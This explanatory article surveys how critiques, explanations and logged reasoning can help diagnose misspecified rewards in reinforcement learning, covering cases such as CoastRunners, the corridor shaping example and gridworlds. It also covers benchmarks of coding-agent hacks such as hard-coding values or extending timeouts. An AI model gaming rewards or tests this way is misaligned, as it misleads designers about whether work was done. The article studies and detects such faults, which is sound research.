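# Natural-language feedback for diagnosing misspecified rewards in reinforcement learning agents

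## Rewards, returns and the texts written about an agent

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. The designers choose the reward, usually as a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. If the stand-in is faulty, an agent can score well and still fail at the job its designers intended, and the score alone will not show the failure. Designers can also look for signs of failure in text, including critiques of what the agent did, explanations of why it did it, and the reasoning that agents built on language models write down as they work.

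The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the object of the game to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and they put the game into an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

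Anyone reading only the benchmark would have concluded that the agent raced better than people do. The sentence "The boat is going round in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets, and it never finishes" would have corrected this, even for a reader with no knowledge of machine learning. In this case, however, no text revealed the problem. Clark (2025) recalls in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that he and his co-author Dario Amodei had a screen recording of the boat, and that Amodei commented on finding the behaviour that it "explains the safety problem". Written accounts become useful when there is too much for people to watch, such as ten thousand attempts or a day's worth of shell commands. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human evaluation might have kept the agent from circling, but offered this as a possibility to explore and reported no trial of it.

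### The basic terms

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action. For the boat it is a neural network that takes in the state of the game and puts out a steering command. A *trajectory*, or rollout, is the record of one attempt: the states, the actions and the rewards, in order. The *reward function* assigns the number at each step, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give the usual form:

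G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less. The return is a single number for the whole trajectory, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average return.

The *intended objective* is what the designers want, whether or not the reward measures it. *Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between this objective and the reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines *reward hacking* as gaining high reward by exploiting such a mismatch. Misspecification is a property of the reward function, so it can exist even when the agent's behaviour doesn't exploit it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) gives an example in which simulated cars merge onto a highway and the reward seems to encourage fast traffic. Smaller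 policy networks let the merging car in, but larger ones with the same reward exploited the misspecification by stopping the car.

CoastRunners is awkward to experiment on, so Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a version of it on a small grid. The boat should sail clockwise round a track. It loses 1 point for every move and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the arrow's direction. A second score, hidden from the agent, represents the intended objective as clockwise motion minus counter-clockwise motion. The boat can exploit the visible reward by stepping off an arrow tile and back on again, which gives a net gain of 1 point every two moves. Sailing properly round the track earns no more than this.

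Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, had language models play this game in episodes of 50 moves. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, with no training on the task, sailed laps and had an average return of 24.07 and a hidden score of 48.42. Smaller Qwen2.5 models (7 and 14 billion parameters), trained on the reward, ended up rocking back and forth on one arrow tile, with a return of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. The returns differ by only about two points, so the score in this miniature barely distinguishes the two behaviours, whereas the score in CoastRunners was misleadingly high.

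### Why an agent goes round in circles

An agent may repeat itself for at least three reasons that look alike on screen, and only one of them requires a new reward. A boat may circle, for example, because circling earns reward.

The reward may pay for the loop. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collect several cases besides CoastRunners. In a StarCraft II benchmark, designers rewarded a team of agents for damage to enemy units, including damage to their shields. Some of those units regrow their shields, and the agents learned to let them recover and then hit them again instead of finishing them off. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents camped in the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards the game's actual goal. Dharna and colleagues add a useful qualification, which is that nobody can find such a fault by reading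 the reward function alone. Points for targets are harmless on a course where targets stay down. They become a trap when targets come back and there is a lagoon to turn in. A designer can therefore repair either side, by paying for something else or by changing the environment. (Google DeepMind (2020) classes the boat's targets as reward shaping, intermediate rewards meant to make learning easier, which here changed what the best policy was.)

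The cleanest evidence for this cause comes from changing only the reward. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports something close to this on the miniature boat race. Ten small networks trained on the true return all learned to circle the track and earned the maximum. The paper also reports that a network trained only on the arrow-tile reward learns the exploit on its own.

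Training can also fail when the reward is sound. In another of the gridworlds, an agent must cross an island to a goal without entering the water, and the reward matches the intended objective. Çağatan and Zhao found that their smaller models learned to walk into the water. Water and goal both end the episode, and the models apparently mistook one for the other. Drowning early also incurs fewer step penalties than wandering about, so a training method that compares attempts favoured drowning. One run of the largest model did reach the goal, with a return of about 45, close to the maximum. The reward was already highest for the right behaviour, but most of the training runs never found it. An agent that paces between two cells under a reward like this one looks just like the hacking boat, but a designer who rewrites the reward will be changing the wrong thing. The return can help distinguish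 the two cases, because it stays low here and is high for a hacking agent, but the designer needs some idea of what return the task would give if done properly.

Finally, the agent may not be able to observe or remember enough. An agent with no record of having just left a corridor can reasonably go back in every time. Language-model agents are exposed to this problem because, as Yang and colleagues note, developers often cut the model's input to a fixed window, which discards earlier text that may matter. The remedy is better sensing or more memory. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reward hacking and observation bugs as separate entries in its table of faults and advises designers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward.

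These causes are hard to tell apart. Çağatan and Zhao also ran GPT-5-mini on the boat race without training it. In the episode they illustrate, the model began oscillating between two cells after step 36. Its logged reasoning at steps 39 and 40 describes the oscillation, which nevertheless continued. They call this reward hacking, but their prompt gave the model only the grid, its own symbol, the four possible moves and a short history of what it had seen and done. The prompt contained no goal or reward, so the model cannot have learned this loop from the arrow-tile reward. The average return, 9.43, is also far below the about 25 that the model would earn by rocking on an arrow tile from the start.

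They tested whether a missing goal explains such failures by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. This raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the score of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which was given no goal. They conclude that the prompt is not the main problem. The comparison shows that one model could work out the task from the grid, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini looped. Forgetfulness might also explain the looping, but the closest test of that used a different gridworld, where giving a trained model ten past steps instead of two did not stop it from taking an unsafe shortcut.

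### Four kinds of text

Texts about an agent differ in who writes them and when, and this fixes what the writer can know.

| Text | Author and timing | What the author has | What the author lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | An outside observer, human or model, after watching or reading an attempt | The trajectory, usually the task description, sometimes the reward code | A view of the policy's internal workings |
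| Post-hoc explanation | Often a separate model, after the act | The trajectory and, in some designs, the policy itself, to query in other states | The policy's reasons, which it must infer |
| Logged reasoning | The agent, before the act | Its instructions and whatever history fits in its window | The result of the act, and often the reward function |
| The agent's own report | The agent, after the act | The result, and as much of its log as still fits | Any assured access to the computation behind its earlier actions |

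The policy controlling the CoastRunners boat produced steering commands and no words, so any text about its behavior could only have been a critique or a post-hoc explanation.

Critics can diagnose a good deal without relying on an agent's stated reasoning. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, uses language models to search every trial for attempts to gain score without doing the engineering. Auditors then check each counted finding by hand against the agent's commands, the instructions and the grader. The agent's stated reasoning can support a finding, but auditors never require it, because models differ widely in how much of their reasoning they reveal.

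Logged reasoning relates to the act differently, because it comes first and feeds into it. Yang and colleagues formally define a language model's state as its prompt plus everything it has written so far, and treat each new piece of text as an action that becomes part of the next state. The words "I have been oscillating" are therefore an input to the next move. They may or may not affect that move, and GPT-5-mini kept oscillating.

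An agent's own report on what it did can be unreliable when something depends on it. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that if a long-running agent decides whether its own work is complete, that verdict becomes another hackable reward, and the agent gets better at reaching a favourable verdict while its results in the world don't improve.

### Three claims a text can get right or wrong

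"The boat circles in a lagoon and hits the same three targets whenever they reappear" is a claim about behaviour, and a reader can determine whether it is true by watching the recording.

A text can make a claim about the fault in the reward, for example that the boat gets points each time it hits a target that comes back and none for getting round the course, so circling scores higher than racing. To check this claim, someone has to read the scoring rules and know how the targets behave, because watching the boat is not enough. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes the circling correctly but says that the agent's reward also covered winning the race, whereas OpenAI mentions points only for targets. A designer relying on the survey might try increasing the reward for winning before checking whether there was one.

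"The network turns when it detects that a target is about to reappear" is a claim about the policy's computation, and the recording cannot settle it. OpenAI wrote that the agent times its movement to meet the targets as they return, which is fair as a description. But a fixed turn of the right size, with no sensitivity to the targets, would produce the same recording. Distinguishing the two would require delaying the targets and checking whether the boat adjusts. An explanation's *faithfulness* is the degree to which it reflects the factors that produced the action, and measuring it takes such interventions.

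Ordinary descriptions combine claims about what an agent does with claims about what it represents as a goal. Clark says the boat was "willing to keep setting itself on fire" so long as it obtained its goal, the high score. The fire is on film, but nobody can tell from it whether anything in the network represents a high score as a goal.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for coding agents, separating weaknesses in a grader from evidence that an agent deliberately exploited them. In one case, an agent wrote all seven tests that the task asked for, and all seven passed, but it put them in a new file when the rubric required an existing one. The paper classifies this as a problem with the task's specification or grader, not as reward hacking. A reviewer can correctly identify a grading flaw without having evidence of the agent's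 motive.

Logged reasoning can also change how a good score should be interpreted. In one gridworld, the agent's route crosses a tile that may shut it down, and the hidden score rewards agents that do not resist. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did best of the four models that Çağatan and Zhao tested without training, scoring 41.27. In its logged reasoning, it mistook the tile for an object to collect. It walked into the tile and, when shut down, concluded that the object "must have been picked up". The model scored well on what the designers wanted without understanding that it was being interrupted. This diagnosis depends on the logged reasoning being faithful, because a model that recognised the tile and was indifferent to shutdown would have taken the same path.

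## What theory says a return hides and a text can add

In the miniature boat race, sailing laps and rocking on one tile earned almost the same return. Near-ties like this are easy to construct because a return adds up the rewards from a whole trajectory, and the sum doesn't show what kinds of events produced them or in what order.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, ten steps from a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for every step towards the goal, and no bonus or penalty for a step away. The discount factor is 0.99.

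An agent that walks straight to the goal earns the bonus ten times and the 1 on its tenth move:

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹) + 0.99⁹ × 1 = 0.956 + 0.914 ≈ 1.87

An agent that steps forward and back for ever earns 0.1 on every other move:

0.1 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03

If the episode stops after 23 of these forward-and-back pairs, the sum is:

0.1 × (1 − 0.99⁴⁶) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 1.86

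The agent that arrived has a return of 1.87, and an agent that made 46 moves without getting anywhere has 1.86. A 24th pair of moves would raise the second agent's return to 1.92, above the first's.

The bonus also gives the agent a reason to delay. Stepping forward and back once before setting off earns 0.1, while postponing the 1.87 by two moves loses about 0.04. The same calculation favours doing this a second time, and a third. The best policy under this reward walks nine steps, stops just short of the goal and paces there forever, for a return of about 5.41. Someone watching might well conclude that the agent has trouble finding the last step.

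Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the return in a form that shows how it loses information. For each state s and action a, let F(s,a) be the expected number of times the policy takes a in s, with later visits discounted. The expected return is the sum of R(s,a) × F(s,a) over all states and actions. Even with a wall behind the starting cell, the corridor has ten cells and two moves, so twenty visit counts describe what a policy does. The return combines them into one weighted sum, so very different sets of counts can give the same return.

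### A bonus that a loop cannot collect

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into the same fault as in the corridor while training an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they explain that they rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal.

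An obvious repair is to charge for steps away. In the corridor, a charge of 0.1 per backward step cuts the return from endless pacing to 0.05 and leaves the straight walk at 1.87. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of a safe bonus. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the agent

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

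for moving from s to s′. Over a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_T the discounted total of these payments is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels against the third, and so on down the line. Only the ends survive:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

With γ = 1, a loop that returns to its starting state therefore gains no shaping reward. With γ < 1, a loop of k moves from state s back to s collects (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s), which is usually not zero, but it also delays all later shaping rewards by k moves. If the episode ends in a state with potential 0, or runs forever with bounded potentials, those later rewards total −Φ(s) without the loop and −γᵏΦ(s) with it, so the loop's net effect is zero. Every complete trajectory from the same start state s₀ collects the same shaping total, −Φ(s₀), so the bonus cannot change which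 policy is best. Klassen adds that the value of every policy shifts by the same amount, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any change to the reward, other than adding a potential-based bonus or rescaling by a positive factor, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. They trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that are not potential-based.

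For the corridor, let Φ be −0.1 times the number of steps left, so that the goal has potential 0. The first step forward now gives a reward of 0.109, and stepping back gives −0.09. The discounted shaping rewards total 1 for any agent that reaches the goal or wanders forever. The straight walk returns 1 + 0.914 ≈ 1.91 and endless pacing returns 1.00, a difference equal to the discounted value of the goal. The 23 pairs return 0.37 because the episode stops while the agent is still ten steps from the goal. The return alone now distinguishes success from oscillation, but only because someone had already worked out that the step bonus was at fault.

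Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of the underlying reward, even when that reward is wrong. As far as OpenAI reports, the CoastRunners boat was rewarded only with points for targets, so it had no sound underlying reward to preserve. Designers also often don't use the potential-based form. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) have language models write shaping code for grid-world tasks without requiring that form. They warn that a bonus paid at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish. A one-time bonus for a milestone, such as picking up a key, prevents the agent from collecting the bonus repeatedly but can still change which trajectories it prefers.

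### Which proxies could go wrong

Could a designer choose a reward that is simpler than the intended objective and still be sure that optimising it does no harm? Skalse and colleagues turn this into a question about pairs of rewards. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the reward that captures the intended objective, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy that the designer actually uses. The pair is *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

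J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of rewards is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. The corridor with its original bonus is an example. Switching from walking straight to pacing forever raises the proxy return from 1.87 to 5.03 but lowers the true return from 0.91 to 0. After the repair, every policy's proxy return equals its true return plus 1, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way and the pair is unhackable.

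By the main theorem, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stationary policies (those that choose actions based only on the current state, possibly with some randomness) only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A proxy that is merely coarser than the intended objective, ignoring a few fine distinctions, is therefore hackable.

The reason is easiest to see for policies with memory. Such a policy can toss a weighted coin at the start of the episode to decide whether to follow the best policy or the worst. As the weight λ on the best policy goes from 0 to 1, the expected return rises linearly from worst to best under both rewards. Any third policy π therefore ties with some mixture under the first reward, at weight α, and with some mixture under the second, at weight β. If α and β differ, the two rewards disagree about whether π is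 better than a mixture whose weight lies between them, which makes the pair hackable. So an unhackable pair needs α = β for every policy, and then the two rankings are the same. Stationary policies need a longer proof because they can't remember the result of the coin toss, but the return is still linear in the visit counts and the same conclusion holds.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current step, but nothing about how the environment responds to actions. It still holds when the policies are limited to those that score nearly as well as possible under one of the rewards, or to those that are nearly deterministic. It does not hold for a finite list of policies, where every reward has some unhackable proxy that doesn't just reproduce its ranking. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom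 and a kitchen, all equally valuable. Rewarding it for only the attic and bedroom is safe, but rewarding it for only the attic is not, because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms together.

They admit that this is a strict standard. Their definition is symmetric, so it also counts good behaviour that the proxy undervalues, which an optimiser may never come across. A proxy that is hackable by this definition may also never be hacked in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition the less strict of the two. It is probably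 also closer to what designers worry about.

Under either definition, a designer cannot predict from the mathematics or the proxy's training curve which bad policy the agent will learn. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which proxy and true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept climbing. They recommend validating a trained policy before deployment, which requires evidence other than the proxy return.

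### How much a sentence can carry

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) makes the formal case for language as that evidence. In each of a series of rounds, an agent chooses an action, reads a text about that action, and earns a reward it never sees. Its *regret* is the total reward it missed by not choosing the best action every time.

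A *hypothesis* connects the text to the hidden reward. It is a written description of the problem that determines the reward for every action and the feedback each action would receive. For a film recommender, it might describe one user's tastes. One hypothesis is true, and the agent doesn't know which, but it knows the reward each one assigns to each action. It also has a *verifier*, which compares a hypothesis with an action and the feedback on it, and returns 0 if they are consistent and a penalty of up to 1 if they conflict. Passing the verifier only means that the feedback so far hasn't contradicted the hypothesis.

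Xu and colleagues define the *transfer eluder dimension* to measure how hard such a problem is. It is the length of the longest list of actions in which, for each action, two hypotheses could look nearly the same on the feedback for all earlier actions and still disagree noticeably about that action's reward. When the dimension is low, a few pieces of feedback are enough to determine the reward.

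Their clearest example is a hidden solution of L steps, each chosen from |S| options, and the reward is 1 only if every step is right. The last column of the table below uses |S| = 10 and L = 5 and omits constant factors.

| What the feedback gives | Dimension grows with | Ten options, five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right (the reward) | \|S\|ᴸ | 100,000 |
| The position of the first wrong step | \|S\| × L | 50 |
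| The correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The full solution | a constant | 1 |

The drop from the first row to the second is exponential in L. In the theorem, it comes from information about *where* an attempt failed, which doesn't have to be in prose. The second row's feedback is an index, such as "3", which a program could print.

Xu and colleagues also prove that if the verifier distinguishes hypotheses at least as well as their rewards do, learning from the text is no harder, by this measure, than learning from the reward. Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis that still fits the feedback. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX plays it; otherwise it plays the action with the highest reward under any of them. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^¾ times the square root of the dimension, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A version built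 on Claude Sonnet 3.5 collected more reward at Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model did when it produced one line of reasoning and acted on it. In that version the language model proposes the hypotheses and scores the actions, and Xu and colleagues say it remains to be checked whether current models do this well enough.

These guarantees depend on the feedback being right on average. The formal condition, *unbiased feedback*, is that no wrong hypothesis fits the expected feedback better than the true one. This allows occasional noise, and the proofs extend to small errors. A consistently biased critic violates the condition. If it always blames the agent's perception when the bonus is at fault, the true hypothesis accumulates penalties until HELiX removes it, and HELiX never restores a hypothesis it has removed. The initial candidate set must also contain the true hypothesis.

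*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) presents TRACE, a method that relies less on any single interpretation of a text. TRACE treats each interpretation it extracts from feedback as a proposal and tests it before committing to it. On a film-recommendation task, it succeeded 73 percent of the time with up to 20 evaluated outputs, compared with at most 42 percent for the prompting methods tested against it. When the experimenters corrupted the extracted interpretations, TRACE held up better than a method that simply accumulated them, provided that it still had a reliable way to check for false ones.

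These proofs do not directly apply to reward repair, because the agent in them never sees a reward and so has no faulty one to exploit. Its rounds also have no states, so the model can represent pacing up and down a corridor only as a single action. It is reasonable to imagine a designer in the agent's place, with candidate faults as the hypotheses and critiques as the feedback, but the theorems do not cover that case.

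### One behaviour, many faults

A designer in that position would soon find that even a well-written description of behavior can fit several faults that need different repairs. The sentence "The agent walks up to the goal, then paces next to it and never goes in" accurately describes the best policy under the original corridor reward. It would be just as accurate if the designer had added a bonus for standing in the last cell, or had put a penalty on the goal by mistake. It could also be accurate when the reward is sound and training has failed.

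Potential-based shaping already implies this ambiguity, since shaping with any potential Φ changes the reward but not the optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result to the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies. Behaviour can at best narrow the reward down to a set of rewards related by such changes. Combining kinds of evidence, or behaviour from several tasks, can shrink this set, and the paper stresses that the remaining ambiguity matters only if it affects the reward's intended use. In the corridor, moving the goal one cell further on would distinguish the bonus for the last cell from the bonus for progress, because the agent would pace in the old place under the first and beside the new goal under the second.

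Failed training is harder to rule out. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about rewards learned from user data. If a designer judges such a reward by training a policy on it, a bad policy may mean that the reward doesn't capture what users want, or that training failed to optimise the reward. A critic that sees only the trajectory faces the same ambiguity. A critic that also reads the reward code can rule out some explanations, but if it then names the fault, its success is partly due to having the code.

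### Counting instead of reading

Ordinary logs also expose the corridor loop, without a sentence of prose.

| Measure | Straight walk | 23 forward-and-back pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 1.87 | 1.86 |
| Moves | 10 | 46 |
| Different cells occupied | 11 | 2 |
| Reversals of direction | 0 | 45 |
| Goal reached | yes | no |
| Part of return from the step bonus | 0.96 | 1.86 |
| Part of return from the goal | 0.91 | 0 |

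The last two rows come closest to identifying the fault, because they show that the whole return comes from the bonus. Keeping such totals takes little extra work. Research on agents with several objectives treats the reward as a vector with one component per objective, as Mannion, Devlin and colleagues do in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. A designer with a single objective can likewise log each term of the reward separately before adding them up.

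Wang and colleagues use two of these figures in an automatic check. If the mean shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 0.2, their program warns that the agent may be accumulating bonuses without finishing the task. Applied to the corridor's discounted returns, the rule flags endless pacing, which has a return of 5.03 and no successes. It would also flag the same pacing after the repair, when the return is 1.00, even though the reward is no longer faulty. They call the rule a heuristic, not proof of reward hacking, and turn it off for simulated running and hopping, where no event counts as success.

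Designers can also inspect the reward before training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight simple sanity checks and used them to find flaws in nearly all the reward functions they examined from earlier work on self-driving. Dharna and colleagues' warning still applies to faults like the boat's, which depend on how the environment behaves as well as on the reward.

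A fair test of written feedback has to give the comparison group more than the return. If one group of designers gets only the return and another gets the return plus a critique, the measured effect of the critique will include anything the designers could have learned from a success rate. The first group also needs the counts, and preferably the totals for each reward term.

Counters have gaps because someone has to choose them in advance. Counting reversals catches rocking but misses circling, since the bicycle could circle its starting point without ever reversing. Counting repeated states would catch the circling, but it would also flag a boat sailing proper laps, which passes the same places repeatedly. Splitting the return by term would not have helped OpenAI diagnose its CoastRunners agent if every point in the game came from targets. A critic who knows what a race is can point out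 that the boat never finishes. Once someone has thought to check for finishing, a counter can record it in every later run.

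## Tests of whether critiques and explanations expose an agent's faults

Researchers have used robot videos, coding logs and game-playing agents to test whether critics and explanations reveal an agent's faults. In most of these tests, the researchers planted or labelled the faults beforehand. This let them count right and wrong answers, but the tests don't show how well critics find faults that nobody suspected.

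### Critics that watch a robot

A robot can complete a task and still behave badly, for example by handing over scissors point first or pulling a cabinet door open hard enough to damage the hinge. A reward that depends only on task completion would be the same for this robot as for a careful one. In *Task Success is not Enough*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected such cases to test whether a video-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, can point out the problem.

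The benchmark has 175 short videos of 51 household tasks, arranged into 114 test cases. Each case includes two videos of the same undesirable behaviour, a video of the task done properly, and a list by human annotators of what went wrong. Most of the videos show a person re-enacting robot movements with a grabber tool that looks like a robot's gripper. The critics were OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro. Each received up to 30 frames of a video and was told that the video might show several undesirable behaviours or none.

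*Recall* here is the share of the most serious faults found by the annotators that the critic also mentions. *Precision* is the share of the critic's complaints that are true. The researchers judged precision by hand because a critic may spot something the annotators missed. GPT-4V had a recall of 69 percent and a precision of 62 percent.

Most of the wrong complaints described events that never happened in the video. When the researchers told GPT-4V which events in its critiques had occurred, its precision rose above 98 percent with little loss of recall. In practice, someone would have to supply those checks, but the result suggests that GPT-4V could already identify what people object to and that its errors came mainly from misperceiving the video. Newer models perceive video better, so these figures are best treated as an early baseline.

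People staged these faults, so no reward produced them. The test measures whether a critic can describe an undesirable act correctly, and a designer would still have to connect that act to the reward. That connection is easy to make here, because if the reward depends only on reaching the goal, it does not account for anything objectionable the robot does on the way.

A critic can also report success that didn't happen, especially if it has been told what the robot was supposed to do. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt but asked it for a reward at each moment of the robot "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a short program that based the reward on how much the picture changed from one frame to the next, so any movement earned reward and folding scored as well as unfolding. Memmel and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning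 that a model given the goal judges the robot to be achieving it.

The proposed remedy, D&A (for "describe and assess"), withholds the instruction from the step that describes the video. First, a model lists the objects in the scene, both relevant and irrelevant. A describer then uses that list to narrate the video frame by frame, with a prompt warning that the robot may do things that make no sense. Finally, an assessor reads the narration and the instruction, writes down what the scene would look like with the task fully done, and gives every frame a percentage of progress towards that state.

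Memmel and colleagues filmed 54 attempts at 14 tasks, such as weighing out exactly 16 grams of coffee beans. Half the attempts succeeded and half failed. They compared each method's final scores with the true ordering of the attempts, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for no relationship. D&A reached 0.67 when built on Gemini 3 Flash and 0.79 when built on GPT-6 Astra. A single call to Gemini 3 Flash reached about 0.44, and Robometer, a model trained specifically on robot data, reached 0.56.

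Hiding the task from the describer doesn't help by itself. On an outside benchmark, RBM-EVAL-OOD, a single call scored 0.486, and asking the model to define success first raised the score to 0.561. Separating the describer from the assessor then lowered it to 0.457, because a describer that doesn't know the task may leave out the object that matters. Adding the list of objects raised it to 0.626. (These figures come from the paper's table; its prose reports larger gains.) Stronger models may also need the separation less. On another outside benchmark, D&A with GPT-6 Astra had the same average error, 0.63 points on a five-point scale, as a single call to GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

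If a critic misses a fault, an agent trained on its scores is learning from a misspecified reward. One robot, told to put the fruit in the bowl, kept picking up an ice cream cone and succeeded 10 percent of the time. After about 90 minutes of training with D&A's scores as the reward, it succeeded every time. An earlier method, TOPReward, gave high scores to both attempts with the cone and attempts with the banana, and after training on those scores the robot succeeded only 5 percent of the time.

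D&A can also write out what went wrong and what the robot should have done. It reports that the robot touched the switch without flipping it in one failed attempt to turn on a light bulb, and that it stopped pouring at 14.8 grams in a coffee attempt. Memmel and colleagues did not score these texts for accuracy, but they tested whether the texts helped a model that writes programs to control a simulated robot. The model had 25 attempts at each of 500 starting positions. It solved 11.4 percent of them with no record of earlier attempts, 40.6 percent when it could see its earlier programs and whether each had worked, and 51.4 percent when it also had D&A's text.

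That last comparison adds text to a bare success signal, so it comes close to testing what text contributes beyond a score. But the text contained advice as well as diagnosis, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The model without the text also didn't get any simple measurements, such as how close the gripper came to the object.

### Judging a run alone or beside others

Coding agents leave written logs, so a critic can examine them without interpreting video. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested how well language models find reward hacking in such logs. Their benchmark, TRACE, is unrelated to the method of the same name for learning from feedback described earlier.

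Claude Opus 4.5 wrote long, realistic conversations in which a coding assistant commits one or more of 54 kinds of hack, such as extending a timeout instead of making the code faster. It also wrote conversations in which the assistant does similar work honestly. Three software engineers checked the results and accepted about 81 percent, leaving 268 conversations with a hack and 249 without, each about 26 messages long. The faults were therefore known in advance, and no agent had learned them from a faulty reward.

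Six language models, acting as detectors, read the runs one at a time or in clusters of five or ten, and had to say which runs contained hacking and describe it. The best, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent on single runs and 63 percent when it could compare runs within a cluster.

The paper calls this score the Detection Rate and defines it as the average of the F1 score for hacked runs and the F1 score for benign ones, though it sometimes treats it as the share of hacks found. The F1 score for a class of runs is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. On the benchmark's overall mix of runs, a detector that never flagged a benign run and caught one hack in eight would score about 45 percent, while tossing a coin would score about 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much like that detector on single runs, with perfect precision and very poor recall. Its score rose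 by 34 points when it read ten runs together.

One explanation for why it helps to show a critic several runs together is that the benign runs show what normal work looks like. A hard-coded value or a longer timeout can pass for an ordinary shortcut in a single run, but it stands out when the critic can compare runs. Two other results fit this explanation. Going from one run to five improved identification of the type of hack much more than going from five to ten. Models also did better as the share of benign runs in a cluster rose from 25 to 90 percent.

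Part of the gain could come from the prompt making the model more willing to flag runs. The detection prompt printed in the paper tells the model to compare several trajectories and identify outliers. This instruction makes little sense for a single run, and with ten runs it suggests that at least one is not benign. Clusters containing only benign runs would test this explanation, but Deshpande and colleagues tried only clusters in which 25, 50 or 90 percent of the runs were benign.

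Their clusters imitate a common training method in which a model attempts one task several times and learns from the differences in reward. But the prompt that generated the benchmark asked for a distinctive scenario each time, so the detectors were probably comparing work on different tasks. Comparing attempts at the same task might work better, though it would fail when every attempt has the same fault. Late in training, every CoastRunners boat circles the lagoon, so a critic comparing ten of them would find no outlier. The designer would have to add runs from elsewhere, such as an earlier stage of training or a human player.

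### Explaining a failure that someone has already found

A designer often knows that an attempt failed and wants to know why. In the 2026 workshop paper *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama 3.2 to explain 91 failures by trained agents. In 47 of them, an agent fell through a hole while crossing a frozen lake, and in the other 44, an agent failed to land a spacecraft. The lake prompts give the agent's last two positions and the move between them, while the example prompt for the spacecraft gives the last 50 steps, with the state, action and reward at each.

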